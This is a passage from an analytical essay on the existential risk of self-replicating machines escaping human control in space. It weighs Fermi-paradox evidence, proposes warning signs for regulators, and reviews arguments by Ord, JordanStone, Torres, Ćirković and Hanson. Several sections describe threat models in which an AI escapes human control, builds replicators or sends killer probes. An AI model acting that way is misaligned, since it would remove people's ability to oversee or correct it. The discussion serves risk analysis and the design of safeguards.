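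If the two questions are independent, this makes four equally likely combinations. The untouched Solar System almost rules out the combination of 1,000 builders and a 1 per cent risk, since a runaway would almost certainly have arrived. Only one of the three remaining combinations has the high risk, so the probability of the high risk falls from 50 to 33 per cent. The absence of arrivals is therefore useful evidence, but it is far too weak to show that replicators must be safe.

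Observer selection weakens this evidence further. If runaway replicators had dismantled Earth a billion years ago, people would never have evolved to study the Solar System. Every civilisation will therefore find its home system intact, however common runaways are elsewhere. On a strict version of this view, the evidence rules out none of the four combinations, and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

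One reply is that people would be less likely to exist if runaways were common, so their existence is evidence against frequent runaways. How much weight this deserves depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. The selection objection is also weaker against Tipler's argument than against an argument about runaways, because Tipler's is about harmless explorers, which would not have prevented humans from evolving.

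Selection is also less of a problem for observations of distant stars, because people could survive to see a disaster there. A population of machines that surrounded its star with solar collectors would give off infrared light. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, searches with two infrared space telescopes, IRAS and ISO, found no such swarms of collectors. However, dust around young or dying stars can look similar, and the searches would probably have missed a runaway that had consumed only a few asteroids.

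Most industrial accidents with self-replicating machines would start inside one planetary system. The lack of observed alien probes is therefore mainly evidence about replicators that can travel between stars, and hardly any evidence about whether a company could lose control of a factory on the Moon.

### Measurable warning signs

Engineering tests could provide better evidence. Four measurements would track the parts of the chain that are most likely to change:

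| Warning sign | What to measure | Level that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Closure in tests | Share of a working copy's mass that the machines made from raw rock | 100%, with copies that can also copy themselves |
| Imports per copy | Mass and type of parts from Earth, and how many are in stock | Enough stock for many copies |
| Off-Earth launch capacity | Tonnes a year that local equipment can launch | More than the mass of one seed |
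| Time without human intervention | Longest run without a repair, command or software fix from people | Longer than one doubling time |

A closure test should start with raw rock and, as in Phase A of the NASA programme, continue until the copy has made a copy of its own. The developer should also list every imported part, since closure by mass can be misleading.

The number of copies the machines could make without another delivery depends on both the amount of imported parts each copy needs and the stock of those parts on site. If an engineer cut the chips needed for each copy from 100 kilograms to 1 kilogram, the same stock would be enough for 100 times as many copies, and a regulator that monitored only shipments would not detect the change.

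Off-Earth launch capacity shows whether machines could spread beyond their first site. An electromagnetic launcher that sent 1,000 tonnes of satellites a year from the Moon could instead send ten 100-tonne seeds a year, if the seeds could be split into pieces small enough to launch. Regulators should therefore count the launcher's full capacity, even while its owner uses it only for satellites.

Time without human intervention is most informative when compared with the doubling time:

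unattended doublings = time without intervention / doubling time

If machines could run for three years without help and doubled every year, one machine could become eight in that time. Faster designs would leave much less time to respond. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* assumes a 10-tonne factory module that makes two copies every six months, so the population triples twice a year. In two unattended years, one module would become 81. Nobody has tested the assumed six-month cycle.

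Companies may keep people involved because it is cheaper or safer, so records of normal operation could lead to underestimates of what the machines can do alone. To measure that, testers would have to cut off all contact with the machines for a set period, preferably on Earth, where they could still switch off the power.

These measurements would be more useful if assessors wrote down beforehand how each result would change their estimates. The sceptic, for example, sees a 10 per cent chance that someone builds a fully closed replicator by 2100. If a laboratory tried to make a small machine copy itself from imitation lunar soil, the sceptic would expect a 60 per cent chance of success assuming such a replicator is coming by 2100, and a 2 per cent chance otherwise.

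If the test succeeded, the sceptic's estimate should rise from 10 to 77 per cent. The chance of a mass escape would then rise from 0.027 to about 0.2 per cent, assuming the other steps stayed the same. If the test failed, the sceptic's estimate should fall only to about 4 per cent, because one failure would be much weaker evidence than a success.

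## How the scenario compares with other existential risks

Nobody has built a fully closed replicator, whereas thousands of nuclear weapons are ready for use and AI systems are improving every year. Even a government that accepted the estimates of people worried about replicators might therefore decide that its money would do more good if spent on other risks. The comparison depends on how likely each danger is, how far it could spread and whether people could recover from it.

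### Four measures

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. His figures are rough personal judgements, and he gave no separate figure for self-replicating machines leaving Earth.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | How far it could reach | Could people recover? | Would settlements elsewhere help? |
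|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Earth, unless settlements join the war | Probably, if enough people survive | Yes, once they can live without Earth |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Anywhere infected people travel | Probably, if enough people survive | Yes, with quarantine |
| Loss of control over AI | 1 in 10 | Anywhere a signal or spacecraft can go | Probably not | Only if the AI cannot reach or overpower them |
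| Mass escape | None | Anywhere with raw material and energy | Yes at first, then no | Only if they can defend themselves |

Other forecasters give much lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. The gap is partly because Ord also counts disasters that humanity survives without ever recovering its potential.

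The sceptic's and worrier's figures for a mass escape were invented, so we cannot use them for the missing estimate in the table. But such an escape requires so many steps that a probability as high as Ord's for AI is hard to justify.

A mass escape also differs from the others in its timing. A nuclear war does much of its damage in the first days, and the survivors can then start to rebuild. Replicators would do most of their damage years after escaping, when there would already be too many to destroy.

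### How much of the risk comes from AI

An AI system that had escaped human control might well build replicators. But by then people might already have lost their future, and the replicators would only be one of the AI's tools. The risk that replicators add is:

added risk = (1 − *A*) × *S*

*A* is the chance that people permanently lose control of AI first, and *S* is the chance that replicators cause an existential loss if that doesn't happen. Suppose *A* is 10 per cent, *S* is 0.1 per cent, and half of the uncontrolled AIs would build replicators. Runaway replicators would then appear in 5.09 per cent of possible futures, but 5 of those 5.09 percentage points come from futures in which people had already lost control of AI. Replicators would therefore add only 0.09 percentage points to the total risk.

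These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out one way that replicators could make an AI disaster worse. People might recover from an AI takeover confined to Earth, or survive it in settlements elsewhere, but both would be much harder if the AI had factories throughout the asteroid belt. Keeping those factories dependent on chips from Earth could therefore still help.

Some escapes would have little to do with losing control of AI. Someone could release replicators on purpose, using an AI that followed instructions. An unintelligent machine with a broken generation counter could also keep multiplying. But if useful replicators need very capable AI, as Borgue and Hein argue, people will face the danger from AI first. If they survive it, they may have AI systems that can help control the replicators.

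For this century, mass escape therefore looks mostly like a possible consequence of losing control of AI. It would be more of a separate risk if people kept control and were settling other stars. JordanStone wrote in 2026 that making AI systems pursue the goals people intend was the most practical way to reduce such dangers now. But he had warned a year earlier that interstellar missions might leave before anyone solved that problem.

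### Space settlement as insurance

Many supporters of space settlement see it as protection against extinction. Musk, quoted in Nautilus, argued that life on several planets would safeguard humanity in a catastrophe. Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, described settlement as a matter of the "survival of the species". The physicist Stephen Hawking conjectured that humanity could face extinction if it did not colonise space within 100 years.

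Settling several planets protects best against disasters that strike each planet independently. If each planet had a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in a century, the chance of losing both of two planets would be 1 per cent, and the chance of losing all of six would be one in a million. Survivors on any one planet could resettle the others.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković's 2018 reply to critics of expansion, argues that staying on Earth guarantees eventual extinction. It cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid impact wiping out humanity is one in 100 million a year. At that rate, the chance of such an impact would reach 50 per cent after about 69 million years, well within the billion or so years that Earth should stay habitable. This is a good argument for settling space eventually, but not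 for hurrying, because the risk over the next century is only one in a million.

A space settlement can insure humanity against a catastrophe on Earth only if it can survive on its own. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says an early Mars base would probably need a continual supply of parts, fuel and people. If a war killed everyone on Earth, the deliveries would stop and the settlers would die soon afterwards.

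To become independent of Earth, settlers would have to make their own machines, including the machines that make machines. This is almost the same as reaching full closure. The settlers could keep people in charge of every factory, so a settlement could become independent without creating a runaway replicator. But the industry that would let it survive the loss of Earth would also remove the main way for people on Earth to stop a replicator.

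### Dangers that reach every settlement

In a 2025 essay, JordanStone argues that we should not expect space settlement to make civilisation safer in the long run. Volcanoes, nuclear war and asteroid impacts threaten one planet, and an exploding star can threaten several neighbouring systems. Other dangers could spread through a whole galaxy, so more settlements would not put anyone out of reach.

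He gives two guesses for each of these dangers:

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |

These estimates are one author's judgements about technology that does not exist. The 75 per cent estimate for replicators assumes that someone has released them. JordanStone made that guess before he concluded that defenders have the advantage.

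In a 2026 sequel, he gave a 20 to 70 per cent chance, "depending on the day", that any danger of this kind was real and could destroy a galactic civilisation. He still listed replicators among the four that worried him most, along with vacuum decay, faster-than-light travel, and ideas that could ruin any civilisation that encountered them.

*The Precipice* makes a similar distinction. Disease, war and tyranny are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another. Ord thinks uncontrolled AI and vacuum decay would probably affect all the planets.

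*Space settlement and the time of perils* disagrees about AI. It argues that harmful software needs a receiver as well as a sender, and that some settlers might cut off contact with everyone else, perhaps because they had left Earth to protect humanity from this danger. If there were enough settlements, only a few would have to stay isolated for humanity to survive.

One reader replied that a hostile AI would not need anyone to receive its messages, because an automated killer probe is easier to send than a colony of people. They also doubted that distance within the Solar System would protect anyone, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. The essay's writer answered that few attackers would have a reason to hunt down hermits, and that the hermits might see a probe coming.

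The absence of a hostile motive is less reassuring when machines can replicate. A population of mining replicators could reach an isolated settlement in search of metal without being hostile to it or even having detected it. Cutting the radio link would protect the settlers from harmful messages but not from machines already on their way.

### How small risks add up

Even if settlements could defend themselves against most replicators, there would be many places from which someone could release more. JordanStone argues that a tiny chance at each star becomes a near-certainty across a whole galaxy over a long enough time. If *N* star systems each have a yearly chance *p* of starting a galaxy-wide disaster, the chance that at least one does so within *t* years is:

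*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*N* × *p* × *t*)

If people had settled 100 million star systems, and each carried a one-in-a-trillion risk every year, the combined risk would be one in 10,000 a year. The cumulative risk would reach 50 per cent after about 6,900 years and 90 per cent after about 23,000, which is a short time in the life of a galaxy.

The calculation depends on the risk staying constant. If the combined risk starts at 1 per cent a century and then falls steadily, the total over all future centuries can be finite. The chance of never suffering the disaster is then:

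*Q* = *e*^(−*R* / *f*)

*R* is the risk in the first century, and *f* is the fraction by which it falls each century.

| Fall in the combined risk each century | Chance of never suffering the disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% |

A disaster is therefore inevitable only if the risk stops falling or falls too slowly. For example, if the risk were 1 per cent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third, and so on, the total would grow without limit, but so slowly that the chance of disaster would take more than 10^29 centuries to reach 50 per cent.

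The combined risk also depends on the number of settled systems. If that number doubled every century while the risk at each system halved, the combined risk would stay the same. But travel times would keep the number from doubling indefinitely. If the frontier moved at a steady speed, the number of systems would grow roughly with the cube of time at most, so halving the risk at each system every century would eventually reduce the combined risk.

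For replicators, *p* should include the chance that a release succeeds. If only one release in 100 could overcome the other systems' defences, the 6,900 years would become 690,000. Even a successful release would only start the disaster, and distant systems would have a long time to prepare.

If there were a 50 per cent chance that no replicator could ever overpower a prepared defender, the chance of disaster could not exceed 50 per cent, however many systems people settled.

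### The safest number of planets

Ord, who commented on JordanStone's essay, combined the insurance argument with the accumulating risk in a simple model. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. For *n* planets, the approximate chance of losing everything in a century is:

*P* = 0.1^*n* + *n* / 1,000,000

The approximation works when the second term is small. For very large numbers of planets, the formula from the previous section gives the right answer.

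| Planets | Chance of losing everything in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

In this example, the first five extra planets make people much safer, and every one after that makes them slightly less safe. The model shows how settling Mars could make people safer, as supporters of settlement argue, even if settling the galaxy would make them less safe, as JordanStone argues. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, so the model does not show that six planets would be best in reality.

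It also suggests a cautious way to expand. People could get nearly all the insurance from a few settlements in the Solar System, without sending anything to other stars. These settlements would not protect them from a replicator in the Solar System, though, because it could reach all of them.

### What would make the risk fall

Ord thinks people might reduce humanity's own risk to 1 per cent a century without too much difficulty. If that total were divided equally among 100 billion systems, the risk from each would have to stay below one in ten trillion a century. The true probability of failure would have to be that low, though Ord does not think people would need to be that confident in their safeguards.

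Reducing the number of systems that could cause a disaster would lower the risk. Ord suggests sending out uncrewed machines to collect energy, or letting settlers live in virtual worlds from which they cannot affect anything outside. The machines would still need safeguards, particularly if they could copy themselves. Local enforcement, such as Forethought's nightwatchmen, would also make independent releases less likely.

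JordanStone's sequel considers limiting how much energy or material any one civilisation may own. Such a limit could help prevent a disaster that requires the output of many stars, but it would do much less to stop replicators, because a single seed can be small and would gather its own resources after it left.

He considers agreement between settlements one of the strongest reasons for optimism. Civilisations that reasoned well might all conclude that they should not risk destroying the galaxy, even if they disagreed about everything else. But agreement would not prevent accidents, and a few exceptions among 100 million systems could be enough to destroy the galaxy.

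Replicators might also become less dangerous as people settled the galaxy, because escaped machines would find fewer uninhabited star systems where they could multiply undisturbed. The risk would then be highest during that expansion, rather than constant from year to year as in JordanStone's argument.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the claim that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Whether this is true affects how much good people can do by reducing risk today. Thorstad thinks the claim is probably false, and that believing risks are high usually weakens the case for making their reduction a priority.

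If the risk is the same every century, removing it for one century adds only one century to humanity's expected survival, however high the risk is. At 10 per cent a century, humanity would survive nine more centuries on average. Removing all risk from the next century raises that only to ten, because the danger returns afterwards. At 1 per cent, the average rises from 99 centuries to 100. Preventing an escape now would be worth far more if people later found a lasting way to control replicators.

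### Deudney and Torres against expansion

Some critics think expansion would create new dangers even before people reached other stars. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues that war could remain devastating across the Solar System because weapons would become powerful enough to offset the larger territory. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes his comparison with "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He also expects giant lasers to put some planets within almost immediate reach of one another, though he accepts that the distances would be too great for this in the outer Solar System and beyond.

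The essay objects that islands with terrible weapons can still be safe if nobody can deliver the weapons quickly. It adds that settlements far apart would have less to fight about, like Bolivia and Bhutan, which presumably stay at peace because they have little to do with each other. Replicators would weaken both points, since the machines could build weapons after they arrived and might compete with settlers for the same asteroids.

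The philosopher Émile Torres, who published as Phil Torres at the time, was inspired by Deudney's work and developed an argument about interstellar war. Nautilus published a short version in 2018. The argument's premise is that settlers on different worlds will grow apart as evolution and technology change their bodies and minds and they develop their own languages, religions and governments. Eventually, some may not believe that others can feel pain.

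Groups that cannot understand each other will have trouble trusting each other. If one builds defences, its neighbour may take them for preparations to attack, and so arm itself too. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when both sides want peace.

On Earth, a government can reduce the danger by punishing whoever attacks first. Torres thinks space is too large for this. The planet candidate Gliese 581 d is 20.4 light-years away. A spacecraft travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to get there, and a message confirming its safe arrival would take another 20 years to reach Earth.

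Threats of retaliation might not work either, because with billions of civilisations, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. A peaceful civilisation might also strike first because it feared what a neighbour could do later. Torres concludes that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely.

Replicators would make several steps of Torres's argument more plausible, though the argument does not depend on them. A self-replicating weapon could be many generations removed from the people who launched it, which would make its origin harder to trace. An industrial replicator might be mistaken for the start of an attack. The argument is less convincing for settlements near Earth, where people could exchange messages within hours and would have had little time to grow apart.

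### Ćirković's reply to Torres

Ćirković calls the argument serious but thinks it assumes human motives will persist too far into the future. He attributes aggression and the desire for territory to natural selection. If later civilisations consist of digital minds that can copy themselves easily, he expects them to lose these motives. He accepts that people with different goals could still come into conflict, but says critics must show that this would lead to war.

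He also thinks Torres treats very different kinds of expansion as one. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours, while messages to nearby stars would take years or decades, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. Only much larger distances would produce some of the isolation that Torres describes. Forethought puts the longest delay in a lasting empire at about three months, which makes his comparison with nearby stars look optimistic, but his point about Mars is sound.

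Ćirković expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage in interstellar conflict, for reasons similar to those JordanStone later gave. He adds that attackers would gain little from plunder, because desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers wanted, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources.

This would deter attackers who wanted a profit, but not those who wanted to kill. It also assumes that attackers can choose another target, but mindless replicators would go wherever their instructions sent them, and a fault in those instructions could send them to an occupied system.

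He is equally doubtful about weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars away from one another would take at least 6 × 10^50 joules, as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release. This rules out a crude superweapon, but replicators could end a civilisation without moving its stars, and could collect the energy they needed as they spread.

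Ćirković's moral objection is that if differences between groups lead to war, as Torres argues, a government could use the same reasoning to justify suppressing differences on Earth. He thinks history is evidence against this reasoning, since many of the worst atrocities came from attempts to force people to be alike. His objection is strong against a ban on diversity but weaker against a ban on unlimited replicators, because settlers can live in very different ways without them.

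Finally, he argues that humanity could not make space peaceful by staying on Earth. If other intelligent species exist, one of them might take the resources people had given up. And if expansion always leads to war, as Torres fears, people confined to Earth would be easy targets. Torres's argument assumes that no other advanced species is around, so this reply depends on whether one is, which nobody has settled.

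### Burning the cosmic commons

People could also lose most of their future without a war. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonists who settle around a star, build up their industry and launch seeds to stars farther out. Nobody can enforce property rights over the empty stars, so whoever arrives first takes them. After many rounds, the only colonists left near the frontier will be those who spread as fast as they can.

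*The Great Filter* explains that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. This happens even if no one values speed.

Suppose two groups leave the same region and spread from star to star, with each star 10 light-years from the last. Both travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years. The first group spends 100 years at a star before moving on, and the second spends 1,000 years building a pleasant society. After 11,000 years, the first has spread 550 light-years and the second 100. The sphere the first group has reached has about 166 times the volume, so it could hold more than 99 per cent of the settled stars.

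The same competition could favour spending more and more of each star's resources on launching the next seeds. Replicators whose only interest was spreading would be ideally suited to it. They could leave everyone on Earth unharmed and still use up the places where people might have lived. Ćirković calculated that the Local Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support about 10^46 people per century.

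Ćirković argues that competition would remove machines with pointless goals, so a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lose to one whose goal was to make spaceships. He may be right about paperclips, but a machine whose only goal is to make spaceships is very close to Hanson's fastest colonist. Competition would select goals that helped machines spread, whether or not anyone else thought them worthwhile.

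Catching the leaders would be difficult. Hanson wrote in an email discussion of his paper that the resources needed rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Nearby colonists would have to enforce any rules, and they would be under the same pressure to hurry. This is one reason to agree on rules before the first seeds leave.

The claim that a race would use up most of the resources is less certain. *Space races* notes that Hanson assumes short journeys and many generations, which give selection time to work. If probes flew directly to distant galaxies, there would be only a few generations, and their builders might behave differently. The launches in Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest design would use only six hours of the Sun's output. A star like the Sun shines for billions of years, so almost all its energy would be left.

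Colonists who cared about good lives could also copy the fast strategy and postpone building a pleasant society until the frontier had passed. They would lose very little by waiting 1,000 years if they could then keep their star for a billion. But they would have to defend the star against later arrivals, and each generation would have to remember why it was waiting.

Hanson (2008) thinks the outcome depends on how strongly people coordinate at a crucial time. Competition would decide who spread unless people coordinated, in which case they could choose to leave some stars alone or use them more slowly.

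### Would a universe of replicators be worthless?

Whether this would be a tragedy depends partly on whether the machines have experiences. If they have none, nothing good or bad happens to them, and most people would see little value in a galaxy full of them, however intelligently they behaved. JordanStone makes a similar point about aliens and says it would be a disaster if beings without feelings replaced humanity.

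Conscious replicators would be harder to dismiss as worthless, because they might have friendships, interests or kinds of happiness that people have never imagined. Ćirković, crediting the risk researcher Seth Baum, accepts that a peaceful galaxy run by non-human minds could be highly desirable on some ethical views. It would still count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, because humanity would have lost its potential. Someone who cares about good lives regardless of species might find such a galaxy as good as one run by humans.

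Intelligence alone would not make those lives good. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* expresses doubt that there is a moral truth for advanced minds to discover, and adds that they might not care about it anyway. Many clever people know that farm animals suffer and still eat meat. An arbitrary artificial mind might have no empathy.

If replicators competed to spread fastest, they would keep whatever mental abilities helped. Distress might be useful if it made a machine avoid damage, while enjoyment that slowed its work might disappear. But a machine could also respond to damage without feeling anything, as existing machines appear to do. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say which is more likely.

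This uncertainty matters because there could be so many machines. A 1 per cent chance that replicators around 100 billion stars would suffer has the same expected suffering as certain suffering around a billion stars. A similar chance of happiness would count equally in the scenario's favour, unless preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

People might not use space any better than the machines would. Althaus and Gloor (2019), in *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, warn that either humans or AI with the wrong goals could create enormous suffering by colonising space. On that view, stopping the replicators would not be enough to make the future good, because the outcome would also depend on what people did in space.
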